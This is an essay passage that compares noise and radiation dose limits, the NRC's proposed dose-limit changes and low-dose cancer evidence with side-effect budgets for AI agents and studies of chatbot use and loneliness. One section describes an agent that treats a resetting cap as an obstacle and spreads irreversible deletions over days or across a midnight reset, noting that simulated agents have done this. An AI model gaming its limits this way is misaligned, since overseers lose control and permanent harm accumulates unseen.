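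The difference is largest for short, loud exposures. The US construction noise rule, as J. J. Keller reproduces it, gives the example of a worker exposed to 110 dBA for 15 minutes, 100 dBA for 30 minutes and 90 dBA for 90 minutes. These exposures are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.188 of the daily limit, which add up to 0.938, so the total is permissible. Under NIOSH's formula, the same day comes to about 1,270% of the daily limit, and four-fifths of that is from the 15 minutes at 110 dBA. The construction rule also states that sudden impacts should not exceed a peak of 140 dB, however quiet the rest of the day is.

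Both noise tallies reset to zero each morning. A daily reset suits the temporary dullness of hearing that people notice after a loud day, which often fades overnight, but not permanent hearing loss, which builds up over years. A daily limit can protect against permanent loss only if the agency set it by studying people exposed day after day for decades.

### Radiation: one year or five?

The cancer risk from radiation is usually assumed to depend on total dose and not to fade with time, though a dose that arrives slowly is assumed to have somewhat less effect. Adding up dose over a lifetime would fit this assumption best, but regulators mostly use shorter periods.

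In the United States, the limit on effective dose for workers is 50 mSv (5 rem) in any year. ICRP recommends a limit of 20 mSv a year averaged over defined five-year periods, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. A worker who received the full limit throughout a 40-year career would accumulate 2,000 mSv under the American rule and 800 mSv under ICRP's. At the nominal risk of 5% per sievert, the added risk of fatal cancer would be about 10% and 4%, respectively. These are extreme cases, as the NRC finds that workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limits.

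ICRP's five-year periods also have a weakness if they are fixed blocks. A worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next without exceeding 100 mSv in either block. That adds up to 200 mSv in four years, as much as the American limit allows.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let American workers exceed the annual limit if their doses in earlier years had been low enough. Under a "planned occupational dose limit extension", an employer could authorise up to 100 mSv in one year, as long as the worker's total for that year and the four before it stayed within 250 mSv. The employer would have to authorise the extension in writing beforehand, check the worker's five-year record and explain the risks. Minors and workers who have declared a pregnancy could not take part, and the annual limit for the lens of the eye would still apply.

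A worker who has received 10 mSv in each of the past four years has used 40 of the 250 mSv. Of the remaining 210 mSv, the single-year cap would allow 100 mSv this year. According to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*, the NRC expects employers to use extensions sparingly, for jobs such as refuelling reactors, and the rule could take effect in early 2027.

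The NRC argues that annual limits were always "essentially fractionated lifetime totals", used because a lifetime total is impractical to measure. If so, a worker who stayed far below the limit for four years has taken less risk than the limits allow, and can take some of the remainder later without exceeding the allowed total. Under the linear model, harm depends only on the total dose, so the timing of that dose within five years makes little difference, and the 100 mSv cap is there to prevent injuries that occur only above a threshold.

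The NRC sets no lifetime dose limit that its annual limits could be fractions of, and this is the weak point. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports an objection from Nicole Martinez, a Clemson University professor and ICRP member. Martinez isn't necessarily worried by one year above 50 mSv, but doesn't see how the agency can extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. Martinez also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, which would make their consent less than voluntary.

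An existing procedure for planned special exposures does track the extra dose over a worker's lifetime. It also allows twice the annual limit in a year, but it caps the extra dose at five times the annual limit over the worker's life, and the employer must first establish the worker's lifetime record. No employer has used the procedure in the 35 years since the NRC introduced it. The NRC attributes this to the paperwork and the expectation that such exposures would be exceptional. It would keep this procedure and add the new one, which few employers would have reason not to use.

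The new five-year total also has a gap, at least on a literal reading. The proposed text requires the employer to check the total only when authorising an extension, and dose from an extension does not count against the ordinary limit in later years. A worker with a clean record could receive 100 mSv in each of two years under extensions and then the ordinary 50 mSv in each of the next three, for a total of 350 mSv in five years. Checking the total every year would close the gap.

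A second proposal would change when employers must report accidents and mistakes. At present, an employer must report an unplanned dose above the annual limit. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) explains that under the proposed rule, the employer would report it only if the five-year total exceeded 250 mSv for a worker or 5 mSv for a member of the public. Suppose a worker received 10 mSv a year for four years and then, because of poor record-keeping, 80 mSv in the fifth. The employer would have broken the annual limit, but the total would be only 120 mSv, so this provision would not require a report. The extra cancer risk may be modest, but the poor record-keeping is still worth knowing about, because the next worker it affects may have a much higher total.

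For the same reason, the NRC proposes deleting a short-term limit for the public of 0.02 mSv in any hour. It argues that a person could receive the whole annual allowance of 1 mSv at once with minimal effect on safety. That is reasonable for cancer risk, but an hourly limit also gives early warning, since a source at that rate would use up the annual allowance in 50 hours. The agency notes that operators may voluntarily keep such limits to help investigate abnormal conditions.

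### Which AI side effects recover?

For an AI system, the equivalent of a half-life is the time the affected person or system takes to recover after the side effect stops. A website overloaded by an agent's requests usually works again within minutes, so a limit on requests per minute is enough, and a yearly total would be of little use to the site's owner. But a leaked medical record never becomes private again, so a monthly allowance for leaks would let permanent harm keep growing.

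The body-burden equation doesn't capture what happens to deleted files. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, a wrongful deletion is fully reversible on day 29 and permanent on day 31. The loss doesn't shrink in the meantime unless somebody notices and restores the file. The useful window is therefore a review period, which has to be shorter than 30 days. That is hard to achieve because Bajaj found that silent failures typically come to light weeks or months later.

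The equation also assumes that recovery speeds up as the burden grows, but people can only clean up so much in a day. Suppose a marketplace's moderators can remove 200 fake reviews a day. They can keep up with 190 new ones a day, but at 210 the backlog grows by ten a day, or more than 3,600 in a year, without levelling off. A small increase in output by AI systems could therefore turn a harm that clears into one that accumulates, so whoever runs a budget would need to know how close the moderators were to their capacity.

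The half-lives of chatbots' effects on users are mostly unknown. A lost night's sleep probably takes days to make up. Isolation, or lost confidence in one's own judgment, might take months to reverse, or might not reverse at all without outside help. Researchers could estimate these half-lives by following people after they stop or cut down on chatbot use, much as toxicologists measure how fast a substance leaves the blood. Until they do, any averaging window for a side-effect budget is a guess, but the table above suggests choosing a longer one, because a short trial will underestimate any effect that clears slowly.

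Whether a financial loss limit should reset daily depends partly on who bears the losses. The company in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's example has a daily limit on residual loss, meaning loss it cannot undo. The company itself may still recover if it earns enough to absorb such losses regularly. A daily reset is then defensible, provided the limit is based on what the company can afford over a year. If the same agents cause customers to lose money, the company's income doesn't help those customers, and resetting the account each morning would only erase the record of what they had lost.

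### What resets allow

If a limit resets, an agent can stay within it by spreading its side effects over time. An agent allowed ten unrecoverable deletions a day can make 3,650 in a year without exceeding its limit. An agent with a long clean-up task may do this without bad intent, by stopping when it reaches the cap and continuing the next day. An agent that had learned to treat the cap as an obstacle could do the same deliberately, as simulated agents have done.

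The limit is meant to spread out side effects when whatever they affect can recover. Spreading requests to a website over the day is considerate, just as ACGIH recommends an hour between peaks in exposure. But spreading out permanent harm doesn't help the people harmed, and it makes the harm harder to see.

Fixed resets also let an agent use two periods' budgets in quick succession. With a cap of 1,000 unsolicited emails a day and a reset at midnight, an agent could send 1,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another 1,000 at 12:05 a.m. A rolling window prevents this by always counting the previous 24 hours. It requires storing the time of every action, which computers do easily. An agent could still build up a large total over time while staying under the daily cap, so a second limit over a longer period is needed.

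The workplace combination of limits seems a sensible model for AI agents. An operator might set a ceiling on any single action (because one act can exceed a whole budget), a rolling daily limit to control bursts, and a lifetime limit for permanent harm. The lifetime total would have to carry over across restarts and new versions, just as an American worker's radiation record includes doses from earlier employers. Otherwise, the agent would receive a fresh allowance each time.

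A side-effect budget that never resets eventually runs out, and a useful system would then have to stop. Someone will then want to raise the limit, as the NRC proposes to do for workers who are needed for a particular job. It is better to decide in advance who may approve an increase and on what evidence, including how much permanent harm the system has already done.

### Break reminders for chatbot users

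The legal rules closest to exposure limits for chatbots require timed reminders. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. It does not require operators to suggest a break. California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, applies when an operator knows that a user is a minor. Its companion chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Draft rules issued by China's internet regulator in December 2025 would require providers to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

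None of these provisions caps use, because a user can dismiss the message and carry on. In workplace terms, they are more like warning signs than exposure limits. They also count only unbroken use. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes, three times a day, spends eight and a half hours on it but might never see a three-hour reminder if the operator restarts the clock with each session. A daily or weekly total would catch this. Heavy use over months is most likely to cause slow harms, and a timer on continuous use is poorly suited to detecting it.

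Evidence from other industries suggests that reminders have small effects. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-game pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined 1.6 million sessions on a gambling site that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive slot games. Of the players who saw a plain message, 0.67% stopped. That share roughly doubled, to 1.39%, when the message also told players how unusual such long sessions were and corrected common false beliefs about gambling. These figures are only a rough guide for chatbots, because chatbot users may respond more readily than people deep in a gambling session and the reminder comes at a different point.

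Hard limits on time may not work either. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. The data did not separate minors from adults, so the analysis could have missed a fall among minors. But minors may also have evaded the limit by using an adult's account or moving to another game. If each company applied its own chatbot limit separately, users could likewise move to another chatbot.

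## Is there a dose low enough to do no harm?

Adding up small exposures only makes sense if each of them does some harm. Regulators assume that a low enough level of carbon monoxide does none. They assume that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. Nobody disputes that large doses cause cancer, but people have argued for decades about doses too small for anyone to measure the effect.

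### Five possible curves

A dose-response curve relates the size of a dose to the harm it does. The table compares five shapes by the number of extra cancer deaths among 100,000 people who each receive a dose of D sieverts. The constants are illustrative, and every curve gives 5,000 deaths (5%) at 1 Sv.

| Shape | Added risk at dose D | 1,000 mSv | 100 mSv | 10 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear no-threshold (LNT) | 0.05D | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
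| Threshold | 0 up to 0.1 Sv, then 0.0556(D − 0.1) | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0.025D + 0.025D² | 5,000 | 275 | 25 |
| Supralinear | 0.05√D | 5,000 | 1,580 | 500 |
| Hormetic | 0.06D² − 0.01D | 5,000 | 40 fewer | 9 fewer |

The linear-quadratic curve is almost straight at low doses and bends upward at higher doses, where the squared term dominates. The supralinear curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so the first few millisieverts do the most damage per unit. The hormetic curve dips below zero, which would mean small doses protect people.

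All five agree at 1 Sv, but at 10 mSv their estimates range from 9 lives saved to 500 lost, so a regulator could not determine which one to use even from perfect data on high doses.

### Why burns have thresholds and cancer may not

Radiation burns the skin by killing cells faster than the survivors can replace them. Skin constantly loses and replaces cells, so a few more deaths make no difference, and no burn appears below a certain dose.

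Cancer can start from a single cell that survives with damaged DNA. Radiation passes through the body in separate tracks, and at low doses these tracks miss most cells. Halving the dose then halves the number of cells hit but doesn't make each hit less serious. On this reasoning, the chance of cancer falls in proportion to the dose and is zero only at zero dose.

Radiation would have a threshold for causing cancer only if DNA repair worked perfectly at low doses, or if a single radiation track could not cause the damage that leads to cancer. NRC staff judged in 2012 that this was unlikely, and the agency cites that judgment in its 2026 proposal. The agency also acknowledges that repair and other cellular responses to low doses complicate the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose.

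Some harms are hard to assign to one kind or the other. The NRC now proposes to drop cataracts as its example of a threshold effect, because recent research suggests that they may occur by chance, as cancer does. Conversely, the best-fitting curve for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, among atomic-bomb survivors has a threshold at 0.63 Gy.

Many specialists who accept a straight line at low doses think it should be less steep than high-dose data suggest. In the table, a line from zero to the linear-quadratic curve's value at 1 Sv has a slope of 5% per sievert, but the curve's initial slope is only 2.5% per sievert. A line drawn from high-dose data alone would therefore overestimate the risk of small doses by a factor of two. To correct for this, specialists divide the slope by a dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF), which is 2 in this case. They also apply it to larger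 doses that arrive slowly, because cells have time to repair some of the damage between tracks.

ICRP uses a dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF) of 2, and the usual risk estimate of 5% per sievert already includes it. The NRC says the right value is uncertain and a matter of scientific judgment.

### What the linear model predicts

Someone who received the full American limit for the public, 1 mSv a year, for 70 years would accumulate 70 mSv, or 0.07 Sv. At 5% per sievert, the added risk of fatal cancer is 0.07 × 5% = 0.35 percentage points. The NRC reaches the same figure, which would raise its baseline lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%.

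That means 350 extra deaths, on top of about 20,000, among 100,000 people exposed at the limit all their lives. The NRC points out that hardly anyone comes near this dose, because operators calculate exposure for a hypothetical person who lives, eats and spends time where the dose is highest.

The same calculation applies to much smaller doses. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, Pappas (2026) gives the dose from a coast-to-coast US flight as 3.5 millirem, or 0.035 mSv. Under LNT, that adds a risk of about 1 in 570,000, which is too small for any study to confirm or refute.

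### Bomb survivors and nuclear workers

The most influential evidence comes from the Life Span Study of people who were in or near Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) describes a cohort of 120,321 people, including some who were not in the cities when the bombs fell. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from where they were, what stood between them and the blast, and which way they were facing. They have followed deaths since 1950 and cancer diagnoses since 1958. Eighty percent of the cohort received less than 100 mGy and only 2% received 1 Gy or more, even though the study is famous for its high doses.

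For solid cancers (those other than blood cancers), a straight line has generally fit the relationship between dose and risk well. People who received 1 Gy at age 30 had a death rate from solid cancer at age 70 about 42% higher than unexposed people. Leukaemia risk follows a linear-quadratic curve, which bends upward as the dose rises. Recent analyses suggest that the solid-cancer curve may also bend upward, though Kamiya and colleagues say the reason is unclear and may lie in differences between types of cancer.

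The line is well supported down to about 100 mGy. ICRP says that below that dose, chance variation in the ordinary cancer rate and small biases increasingly obscure any effect. Researchers disagree about the lowest dose at which the evidence shows a risk. *Low dose radiation risks for women surviving the a-bombs in Japan* cites an analysis by Pierce and Preston that found a significant dose response between 0 and 100 mGy, but it also cites the US Environmental Protection Agency's view that the survivors' data cannot demonstrate a risk below about 100 mGy.

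The survivors were also exposed in seconds, while workers usually receive their doses over years. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues studied slow exposure directly in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (2023), which pooled the records of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. All had worn radiation badges, and their average total dose was about 18 mGy. Over an average follow-up of 35 years, 28,089 of them died of solid cancer.

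The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. At that slope, 100 mGy would raise a 20% lifetime risk to about 21%. The researchers then looked only at lower doses:

| Range of total dose | Rise in solid cancer deaths per Gy | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
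| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

There is no sign here of a safe dose at 50 or 100 mGy. If anything, the slope is steeper at low doses, as in the supralinear curve. But the evidence weakens quickly as the dose range narrows. The result for 0–50 mGy would no longer clearly exclude zero under the 95% interval standard in most medical research. The result for 0–20 mGy is compatible with both no effect and an effect several times larger than the overall estimate.

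Press accounts sometimes make the study look more sensitive than it is. Pappas gives its low-dose range as under 100 millirem (1 mSv), but the range in the paper is 0–100 mGy, with an upper limit about a hundred times higher.

The study had no individual smoking records, and smoking could create a false link between radiation and cancer if workers with higher doses also smoked more. Richardson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without lung cancer, and the slope fell only slightly, to 46% per gray. They also found little link between radiation and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking often causes but low-dose radiation is not known to cause.

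The flattening at high doses is harder to explain. Workers hired before 1958, when dose records were poorer, showed a rise of 20% per gray, compared with 122% for those hired later. Poor records may explain part of the difference, but some flattening remained among the workers hired later.

The slope differs in other groups of workers. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) found a 28% rise per sievert for all cancers except leukaemia among 167,003 British radiation workers. Many of these workers are also in the pooled study. The slope for workers at the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak was a quarter to a third of the pooled estimate, although their early doses are very uncertain.

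The worker data don't support the assumption that a dose is much less harmful when received slowly. The pooled slope of 52% per gray is higher than an estimate of 32% per sievert for men exposed to the atomic bombs at working age, though the two are statistically compatible. *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* (Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) compared workers and survivors more closely, using an earlier follow-up of the workers. It matched the groups for age at exposure, gave the two sexes the same weight in each, and found similar slopes, even though the survivors' average dose was six times the workers'.

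### Why very small risks can't be seen

Suppose researchers compare two groups of equal size, one exposed and one not, and follow everyone until death. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the risk of fatal cancer without the exposure and p₁ is the risk with it. Using a baseline of 20% and LNT's 5% per sievert:

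| Total dose | Lifetime risk of fatal cancer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 25% | 1,100 |
| 100 mSv | 20.5% | 100,000 |
| 10 mSv | 20.05% | 10 million |
| 1 mSv | 20.005% | 1 billion |

Detecting the effect of a dose one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference in risk. Real studies can do somewhat better by comparing many dose levels and adjusting for age, but they still need far more people at lower doses. The French workers make up about a fifth of the pooled study, and their data alone gave an estimate of 69% per gray, with an interval from −28% to 177%.

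Even a billion volunteers might not be enough, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for differences between the groups other than radiation dose. Suppose smoking adds ten percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. If the exposed group had half a percentage point more smokers, that would add 0.05 points to its risk, as much as LNT predicts for 10 mSv.

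Failing to find extra cancers at 5 mSv is not evidence of a threshold, since a study would probably miss them even if the linear no-threshold (LNT) model were true. For the same reason, LNT's supporters can't prove it at that dose by counting cancers, so they have to rely on the biology and on extending a line from higher doses.

### The case for hormesis, and the decision to keep LNT

Supporters of hormesis argue that low doses stimulate the body's defences. *A message to Fukushima* claims that bomb survivors with low doses had fewer cancer deaths than the comparison group, and that a curve fits the survivors' data better than a line. A curve does fit better for leukaemia, and may turn out to for solid cancers. But risk can curve upward with dose without ever falling below its level at zero dose, and the low-dose slopes in the worker study are positive, which suggests harm rather than protection.

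Studies of places with high natural radiation have often found less cancer there. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis*, a largely sympathetic review, calls most of this research anecdotal. It notes that such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. One early report found low cancer mortality around Misasa, a Japanese spa known for its radon. Six years later, another study found no difference between Misasa residents with more radon in their homes and those with less.

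In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT, largely on the grounds of hormesis. The petitioners asked it to double the annual limit for workers to 100 mSv, raise the public limit a hundredfold to match, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence for using hormesis in regulation, and noted that none of the national or international scientific advisory bodies supported doing so.

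Most of those bodies back LNT for radiation protection, including ICRP, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, the US National Research Council and the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. In 2005, however, the French academies of science and medicine jointly questioned using LNT below 100 mSv, and especially below 10 mSv.

In May 2025, President Trump called LNT "flawed" in an executive order and told the NRC to reconsider it. He also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would apply.

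The NRC answered in its 2026 proposal that "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative model" existed. It also cited a 2020 analysis concluding that a threshold for cancer, if there is one, is no higher than 10 mSv. A threshold that low would not justify a safe limit near the 50 mSv a year that American workers may receive. The proposal would keep the dose limits unchanged but drop the separate duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

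The NRC describes this as keeping the "linear dose response model" while removing the emphasis on the lack of a threshold. But a risk proportional to dose has no threshold, so the agency can't keep the linear model without accepting that. It can decide that some of the risks the model predicts are too small to be worth reducing, and most of its argument supports that decision.

The nuclear industry now takes a similar position. *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the World Nuclear Association accepts LNT as the best current basis for protection but wants a practical cut-off below which regulators would make no further effort. The association complains that the rules treat nuclear power station workers, who typically receive 0.18 mSv a year, very differently from airline crew, who typically receive 3 mSv. It also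 says strict rules force operators to manage recyclable material as radioactive waste.

Regulators can set a cut-off without a biological threshold if there is agreement that the risk below it is small enough to ignore. Under LNT, 0.03 mSv carries a risk of 1.5 in a million, and most people accept larger risks without thinking about them. The association's claim that clear evidence of harm exists only above about 100 mSv is weaker, because the worker study found that risk rose with dose within the 0–100 mGy range, with a confidence interval well above zero.

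### What each curve would mean for an AI budget

Suppose a company's billing agents wrongly take $10,000 a month from its customers and nobody refunds it. The agents could take $1 from each of 10,000 people or $1,000 from each of ten.

If harm is proportional to the loss, the two cases are equally bad. More generally, if a total S is spread evenly over N people and each unit does harm a, the total harm is N × a × S/N = aS, and N cancels out. The company can then use a single total without tracking who bears it.

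If there is a threshold, spreading the losses out could make them harmless. If losing less than $20 does no real damage to anyone, the losses harm the ten customers but not the 10,000. But the threshold applies to a customer's total losses, not to each company's share. If 25 companies each take $1 from the same person, the total is over $20, and no company can tell that from its own accounts.

If the curve bends upward, a given total loss does the most harm when it falls on a few people. If harm is proportional to the square of each person's loss, taking $1,000 from each of ten people is a thousand times as harmful as taking $1 from each of 10,000. This curve is probably the closest to the truth for money, since $1,000 may be somebody's rent. The company-wide total is $10,000 in both cases, so the budget would also need a limit per customer.

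A supralinear harm, which rises fastest at low doses, calls for the opposite precaution. Telling one colleague about a person's diagnosis may do much of the damage of telling fifty. If harm grows with the square root of the number of disclosures about a person, one disclosure about each of 100 people does ten times as much harm as 100 disclosures about one person. A privacy budget might therefore be set first by the number of people affected and only then by the number of leaks.

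If the dose-response curve is hormetic, zero would be the wrong target. If a little conversation with a chatbot relieves loneliness and a great deal worsens it, a budget that pushed everyone's use towards zero would remove the benefit along with the harm. Studies of users are needed to show which curve fits chatbot use.

### Which curve to assume when nobody knows

The linear model is a sensible starting point, partly because it is simple. An operator needs to know only the harm per unit, not what else has happened to each person, because each unit does the same harm whatever came before.

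A straight-line model of harm can also be roughly right for a population even when every individual has a threshold. Imagine 1,000 people with existing burdens spread evenly from 0 to 100 units, each of whom is harmed above 80. Adding one unit to everyone pushes ten more people over the threshold, and adding two pushes twenty. A small addition is harmless for most of them, but the number harmed rises in proportion to the amount added.

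A supralinear model would be more cautious than LNT, though. If the true curve were the supralinear one in the first table, LNT would underestimate the deaths at 10 mSv by a factor of ten.

Data on AI are also likely to come from a different part of the dose range than data on radiation. Radiation specialists measure harm at high doses and extend a straight line down to low ones, which errs on the side of caution if the real curve bends upward. AI researchers will often study ordinary users and extend the line up to the heaviest ones, which could badly underestimate the harm if the curve bends upward. Suppose half an hour of use a day causes one unit of harm in a trial. For someone who uses the system for five hours a day, a straight line predicts ten units, while a squared curve predicts a hundred.

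If an operator wrongly assumes that there is a safe threshold, many people could be hurt without anyone noticing. If 100 million users each run a 1 in 100,000 risk of a serious harm every year, 1,000 people a year will suffer it. If 5% of people suffer the same harm anyway, detecting the difference would take about 7.5 billion people in each group, by the formula above. The operator could look hard, find nothing and conclude that its system was below the threshold.

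Wrongly assuming a straight line can also do harm. An operator might withdraw a debt-advice service to prevent harms that would never have happened, and the people it would have helped might never know what they had missed. The NRC similarly argues that, in nuclear power, excessive caution over tiny doses may do society more harm than the doses do.

The choice between a linear model and a threshold should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong choice would do. For permanent or serious harms, a linear total with a separate cap per person seems the safer default, because the cap protects heavy users, for whom a straight line may underestimate the harm. A threshold is reasonable where someone can identify the mechanism that absorbs the harm and measure its capacity, as with moderators who can remove 200 fake reviews a day. Even then, someone has to count the fake reviews from every source.

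An operator that assumes a straight line between dose and harm can still ignore trivial effects to save effort, as the nuclear industry proposes. But it should judge what is trivial by the total harm across all users. A cut-off set at a risk of 1 in 100,000 per user would exempt the system that harms 1,000 people a year.

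## Does harm from AI rise with the amount of use?

The best evidence so far concerns people who talk to chatbots. In several studies, heavier users were somewhat lonelier or more dependent on the chatbot than lighter users. But most people choose how much they use a chatbot, and lonely people may choose to use it more. To find out which causes which, researchers have to control the amount of use, and few have.

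### A month of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Participants could choose to talk for longer than five minutes. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1.01 to 27.65.

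Participants who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, after adjusting for their earlier scores, age and gender. The coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), −0.05 for socialising (0 to 5) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (1 to 5). The results section doesn't state the unit of time used for these coefficients, so their direction is more useful than their size. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any jump during that week.

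On average, participants' loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the month. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The random assignment lets us compare kinds of use. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the analysis adjusts for minutes of use, which the assignment itself changed. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. Adjusting for this difference partly undoes the randomisation, so even these results are less secure than they look.

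The narrow range of use is a bigger problem for anyone setting a budget. The average participant barely exceeded the minimum, and nobody averaged half an hour a day. A limit would mainly protect people who talk to chatbots for hours a day, and this trial included no such people.

### Do lonely people simply use chatbots more?

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. If 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others are heavy users, each group has 80 heavy users. Half of the heavy users are lonely, compared with 14% of the light users (120 out of 840). A survey would find loneliness three and a half times as common among heavy users, even though the chatbot caused none of it.

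Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for loneliness at the start, but that adjustment doesn't account for changes in people's lives during the month. A breakup in the second week, for example, may lead someone to feel lonelier and to talk to the chatbot more. Studies of nuclear workers have less trouble of this kind, because early signs of cancer don't lead workers to take on more radiation.

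Social chatbot use and loneliness probably increase each other. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app maker's website, reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more.

Use can also encourage further use. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes with the AI, people were more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study of 981 people with OpenAI. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when conversations turned personal.

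Nicotine would be a closer comparison to AI than carbon monoxide, because exposure to nicotine can make people want more of it. If an early conversation with an AI leads to many later ones, part of its harm comes through the later ones, and a study that adjusts for later use will leave that part out.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, and participants received $40 a week for abstaining.

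Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. This is a small effect, about enough to make a person of average loneliness less lonely than 54% of the group. The fourteen-day group also reported seeing more people in person. The researchers found no effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked.

Some 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so they were not mainly looking for company. When describing how their social lives had changed, some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. The harm may therefore come partly from a chatbot replacing conversations with other people, even when its replies are good.

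The effect of stopping on loneliness barely varied with daily time spent (a coefficient of 0.002). If loneliness rose with daily minutes of use, heavy users should have gained the most from stopping. However, participants estimated their own minutes, and errors in those estimates would tend to hide a real relationship.

People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer did gain more. We would expect this if the effect builds up over months, as a substance does when the body clears it slowly. But early adopters may differ from other users in many ways, and the researchers could not randomise when people had opened their accounts.

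Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The fourteen-day group still reported using AI less than the other group. Their exposure may not have returned to its old level, so the result doesn't establish that the effect has a long half-life.

Participants in the trial also knew which group they were in, and anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week could not take part, which probably excluded the most dependent users. The trial compared only two amounts of use, none and the usual amount, so it cannot show whether harm rises in a straight line with use.

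### Longer studies and better outcomes

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found only a small, indirect link between intensive use of a companion chatbot and lower well-being later. Such chatbots, which users treat as friends or partners, might be expected to do more harm than a work assistant. The study surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Intensity of use at the start did not directly predict well-being at the second survey. But people who began as intensive users tended to remain so, and those who were still using the service intensively had slightly lower well-being. This indirect link was −0.03 in standardised units.

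Spending less time with people in person appeared to account for most of the association. But the second survey measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being at the same time. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends before turning to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey.

Other studies had different results. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial with nearly 300 new university students. Those who texted another student became less lonely. Those who talked daily to a supportive chatbot did less well, with about the same results as those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

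In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) found that people who used Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, on more days, in more sessions and for more minutes were functioning better after four weeks. Each measure of use explained at most about 2% of the variation. Three of the four researchers list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. Self-selection can also make a product look better or worse than it is, and people who feel that an app is helping them are more likely to keep using it.

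Different harms may also change differently with use in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. Under a limit based on loneliness alone, they would appear to be doing well.

### What the companies have counted

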